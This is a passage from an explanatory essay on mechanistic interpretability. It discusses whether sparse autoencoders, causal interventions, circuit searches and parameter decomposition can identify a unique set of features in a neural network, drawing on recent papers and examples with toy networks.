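In the conflict experiment, the models first learned one tree, $T_1$, and then a second, $T_2$, which used the same eight names but separated entities that were together in $T_1$. $T_2$ also had new shared properties. A control model started from the same checkpoint and learned $T_2$ directly, with as many training steps on $T_2$ as the other models. All results are averages over three sets of invented words.

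Generalisation along $T_1$ faded once training on $T_2$ began. Generalisation along $T_2$ emerged but stayed weaker than in the control. Sobotka and colleagues call this interference and suggest that the names retain some trace of their earlier grouping.

$T_2$ may not have replaced $T_1$, although the result looks that way, because $T_1$ would probably have faded anyway. In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped showing the taxonomy and continued with ordinary text, and both the facts and the generalisation decayed within a few hundred steps. The weaker learning of $T_2$ is better evidence of interference, but the control skipped the first phase altogether, so it can't separate the effect of a conflicting tree from the effect of having learned any earlier tree about the same names.

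The experiment also leaves open whether a model can hold both groupings. Because $T_2$ has its own shared properties, an entity could have all its old properties and all its new ones without contradiction, just as a bat has a mammal's anatomy and flies. But the training never required the model to keep the old ones. A test of coexistence would mix sentences from both trees throughout training, then check whether a new property of each kind spreads along the corresponding tree. Sobotka and colleagues also acknowledge that the trees in this study were small and had no exceptions.

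Their last experiment comes closer to testing two groupings at once. They trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on a tree that favoured extending a property from one entity to a second, then wrote prompts whose examples grouped the first entity with a third. With more examples, both models came to favour the third. The weights stayed the same, so the prompt changed which grouping the models followed without erasing the one they had learned. In a somewhat similar way, a question can lead people to sort foods by occasion instead of by kind, but people have both systems in memory, while the second grouping here existed only in the prompt.

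## Can causal tests show which decomposition a model uses?

Most of the ambiguity so far comes from judging a decomposition by how well it describes the activations. The best reply to a pluralist is that a decomposition can also be judged by how well it matches what the network does with those activations. Each later layer multiplies them by fixed weights, so two decompositions that rebuild the same activations could still differ on this second test. For example, several dictionaries may rebuild the activation for a bat, but the next layer processes that activation in only one way.

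A causal test checks whether a decomposition matches how the rest of the network uses the activation. A researcher changes one component of the activation, for example by deleting "blue", and predicts how the output should change. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the edited activation to check the prediction.

### Same activations, different readers

The coloured shapes show how such a test can succeed. Suppose two networks have identical activations $c_i + s_j$ at one layer, and both go on to name the object's colour and shape. In network A, the next layer has six neurons, each of which measures the activation along one colour or shape direction. In network B, it has nine neurons, one for each combination:

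$$g_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(c_i \cdot a + s_j \cdot a - 1)$$

The neuron for blue squares outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on a blue square and 0 on everything else. B identifies a shape by adding the outputs of the three neurons for that shape, and identifies colours the same way. The two networks give the same answers for all nine objects.

Deleting "blue" from a blue square leaves only the "square" direction. In A, the "square" neuron stays at 1, so the network still outputs "square". In B, the neuron for blue squares falls to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and all the others are also off, so the network loses the shape as well as the colour. A behaves as the dictionary of six separate latents predicts, while B behaves as if "blue square" were a single unit. The deletion therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no analysis of their activations could have done.

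A researcher who only turned one object into another, such as a blue square into a red square, would have missed this. The separate dictionary makes this swap by replacing "blue" with "red", and the combined dictionary by replacing "blue square" with "red square", but both change the activation by $c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$. The two dictionaries make identical changes for all 72 possible swaps, so both predict every result correctly in both networks. Swaps are an attractive test because they produce only activations that occur in practice, whereas the deletion that distinguishes the dictionaries produces a square with no colour, which was not in either network's training data.

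Sometimes no intervention can distinguish two dictionaries. The shifted dictionary that the L1 penalty favours differs from the true one only along $n$, the direction in which no activation has any component. If the activations stay fixed, plain gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along the activations it receives, so the layer's response to $n$ stays at its random starting value. Weight decay, which is common and steadily shrinks weights, reduces that response towards zero. Once it is zero, adding, deleting or rescaling any component has the same effect on the output in both dictionaries, so the network's behaviour can't show which one it "really" uses.

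### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such ties in networks small enough that they could check explanations exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of logic gates and where in the network it runs. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

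They tried two strategies. In the first, they listed every circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, so there were more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

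In the second strategy, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match passed if the network and the algorithm kept giving the same output when the researchers changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs, so its values on the four possible input pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to split these values into two groups. Splitting between 0 and 1 makes the neuron an OR gate, and splitting between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Some of the 45,000 explanations may therefore come from forcing continuous values into two categories, which describing the neuron as a sum would avoid. A network could also contain several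 working routes to the same answer, in which case several circuits would be correct. But when two different algorithms pass the same causal test, the test can't show which one the model uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the counts, though going beyond four gates did not lower them further. That offers some hope that language models, which have to do far more with each neuron, have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

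The problem has also come up outside exhaustive searches. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that studied the same model on an algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both appeared valid. Choosing the simpler explanation might not settle such a case, because one can measure simplicity by the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. In the XOR networks, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

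### Successful edits with nearly random directions

Causal tests of SAEs on real models usually measure whether editing a latent changes the intended behaviour and little else. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether doing well on such tests shows that an SAE has found the right directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three versions that were restricted in what they could learn. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder fixed at random values. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

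| Evaluation | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines did about as well as the trained SAEs at causal editing, so a good score on that test is weak evidence for one dictionary over another. The trained latents may still be meaningful. Calling the soft-frozen baseline "nearly random" is also a little misleading, because it has a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that starting direction.

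Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on simulated data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while a variant that picks the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs recovered 3 of the 3,200. The type of SAE can therefore greatly affect how many features are recovered, even when a correct set exists.

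Joshi and colleagues explain what interventions can establish by separating three kinds of question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, one can ask whether certain activations predict refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular change would have made it refuse a specific request that it answered. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. If deleting a circuit lowers the refusal rate, the circuit affects refusal on the prompts tested, but other circuits may too, and the effect may not carry over to new prompts.

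They recommend stating the set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish, which they call an equivalence class, and claiming only what those explanations share. New interventions can shrink the set. In the grid, swaps leave the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries in the same class, but a deletion separates them. New interventions can't always overcome limits in the data. For example, if the sentiment and topic of texts always change together, a method may recover only a mixture of the two.

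### Training on what the network does next

An ordinary SAE's loss ignores everything the network does after the layer in question. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of the effect on the output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

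Here $y$ is GPT-2 Small's normal next-token prediction, $\hat y$ is its prediction when the SAE's output replaces the original activation, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The SAE no longer has to rebuild parts of the activation that don't affect the prediction. A third version also had to keep later layers' activations close to their original values.

| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in GPT-2's loss |
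|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

When the two SAEs degrade GPT-2's predictions by a similar amount, the output-trained SAE needs about 40% as many active latents as the ordinary one. Much of what an ordinary SAE represents therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

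But two SAEs trained only to match GPT-2's output, with different seeds, learned quite different latents. Their reconstructions also led to later activations unlike GPT-2's own, so the model may have been reaching the same predictions through different computations. When Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to match later activations, separate runs learned similar latents, as ordinary SAEs did in the same comparison. The researcher still chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and how much weight to give the later layers.

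End-to-end training doesn't solve the problem of the coloured shapes either. The nine combined latents rebuild every activation exactly, so they leave the output unchanged, and they still have the lower penalty. End-to-end training would therefore favour them even for network A, where the next layer reads colours and shapes separately. The loss is computed with the whole reconstruction put back into the network, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing a single latent.

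### Taking the weights apart

Another group of methods builds deletions into training and decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addressed its high memory use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

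They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_k u_k r_k^{\top}$$

Piece $k$ measures how far the activation points along $r_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. The pieces, plus a correction term for anything left over, have to add up to the network's weights. On any one input, as few pieces as possible should be necessary, and deleting any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should not change the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested this with random deletions, whereas the new version searches for the most damaging ones.

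A small example shows why "in any combination" matters. Suppose the objects are blue or red squares and circles, and part of a layer detects blue by reading along the "blue" direction. One could split this part into two, one for blue squares that reads along ½(blue + square − circle) and one for blue circles that reads along ½(blue − square + circle). The two add up to the original.

| Object | Original "blue" piece | "Blue square" piece | "Blue circle" piece |
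|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Red circle | 0 | −½ | ½ |

On each blue object, the split version needs only one of its two pieces to give the exact output. On red objects, the two pieces cancel, so deleting both is harmless, but deleting only one leaves an error of ½. Both therefore count as necessary on red objects, where the original piece isn't needed. If the four objects are equally common, the split version needs 1.5 pieces on average and the original needs 0.5. The training objective therefore favours the unsplit "blue", whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty favoured the combinations.

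Bushnaq and colleagues found less feature splitting than with transcoders, SAE-like tools that learn to imitate a layer's computation. Their method is probably the most promising answer to the arbitrariness of dictionaries, because it relies on a demanding test of what the network needs rather than a preference about descriptions. Researchers still have to decide how much error to accept in exchange for using fewer pieces, which texts to train on, and how to group pieces that belong to the same mechanism. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant acknowledged that the method couldn't separate two circuits that the model always uses together. Bushnaq and colleagues regard pieces that meet all their conditions as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms.

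The network's own neurons are another candidate. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes of a layer that uses one changes the layer's output. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), related work found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

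Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the hypothesis is right, the list would differ between networks. A small image model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has several for different kinds of car. Many SAEs describe the running total that passes between a language model's layers. No function acts on each axis of that total separately, so neurons don't provide privileged axes there.

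### Choosing by task

If several decompositions pass the same tests, a researcher can choose the one that suits the job. In this pragmatic position, as Méloux and colleagues describe it, an explanation must predict or control behaviour well enough for its purpose, but it need not be the only one. Leask and colleagues take the same approach when they advise choosing a dictionary size for each task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a broader version in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

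Joshi and colleagues warn that success on a chosen measure doesn't show when a result will hold elsewhere. For example, a deletion might suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail on new ones. A pragmatic researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with another seed, dictionary size or method, and report which conclusions still hold.

For the coloured shapes, the claim that turning a blue square into a red square changes only the colour answer holds with the separate, shifted and combined dictionaries. The claim that the layer has a unit for blue holds with only the first two. Someone who wants to change the colour answer can rely on the first claim and ignore the second, but the second matters for a complete inventory of the layer. Researchers shouldn't present a conclusion as a fact about the network if it fails when the dictionary changes. A conclusion that holds across dictionaries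 may still be wrong, because different runs can share the same error.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-held aim of understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). It now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Another is the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

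Some newer tools describe activations in words instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write a description of an activation and another to rebuild the activation from it. A description can include both that an animal is a mammal and that it lives in the sea, without anyone first deciding which categories belong in a dictionary. But the method doesn't determine which description is right, because different descriptions might allow equally good reconstructions.

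Anthropic's decision is not evidence that no canonical set of features exists. Lindsey explains it by the urgency of current safety problems and the usefulness of other methods, and neither bears on whether the set is unique. The team has also found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but a single correct account would be just as difficult to produce if it were very long.
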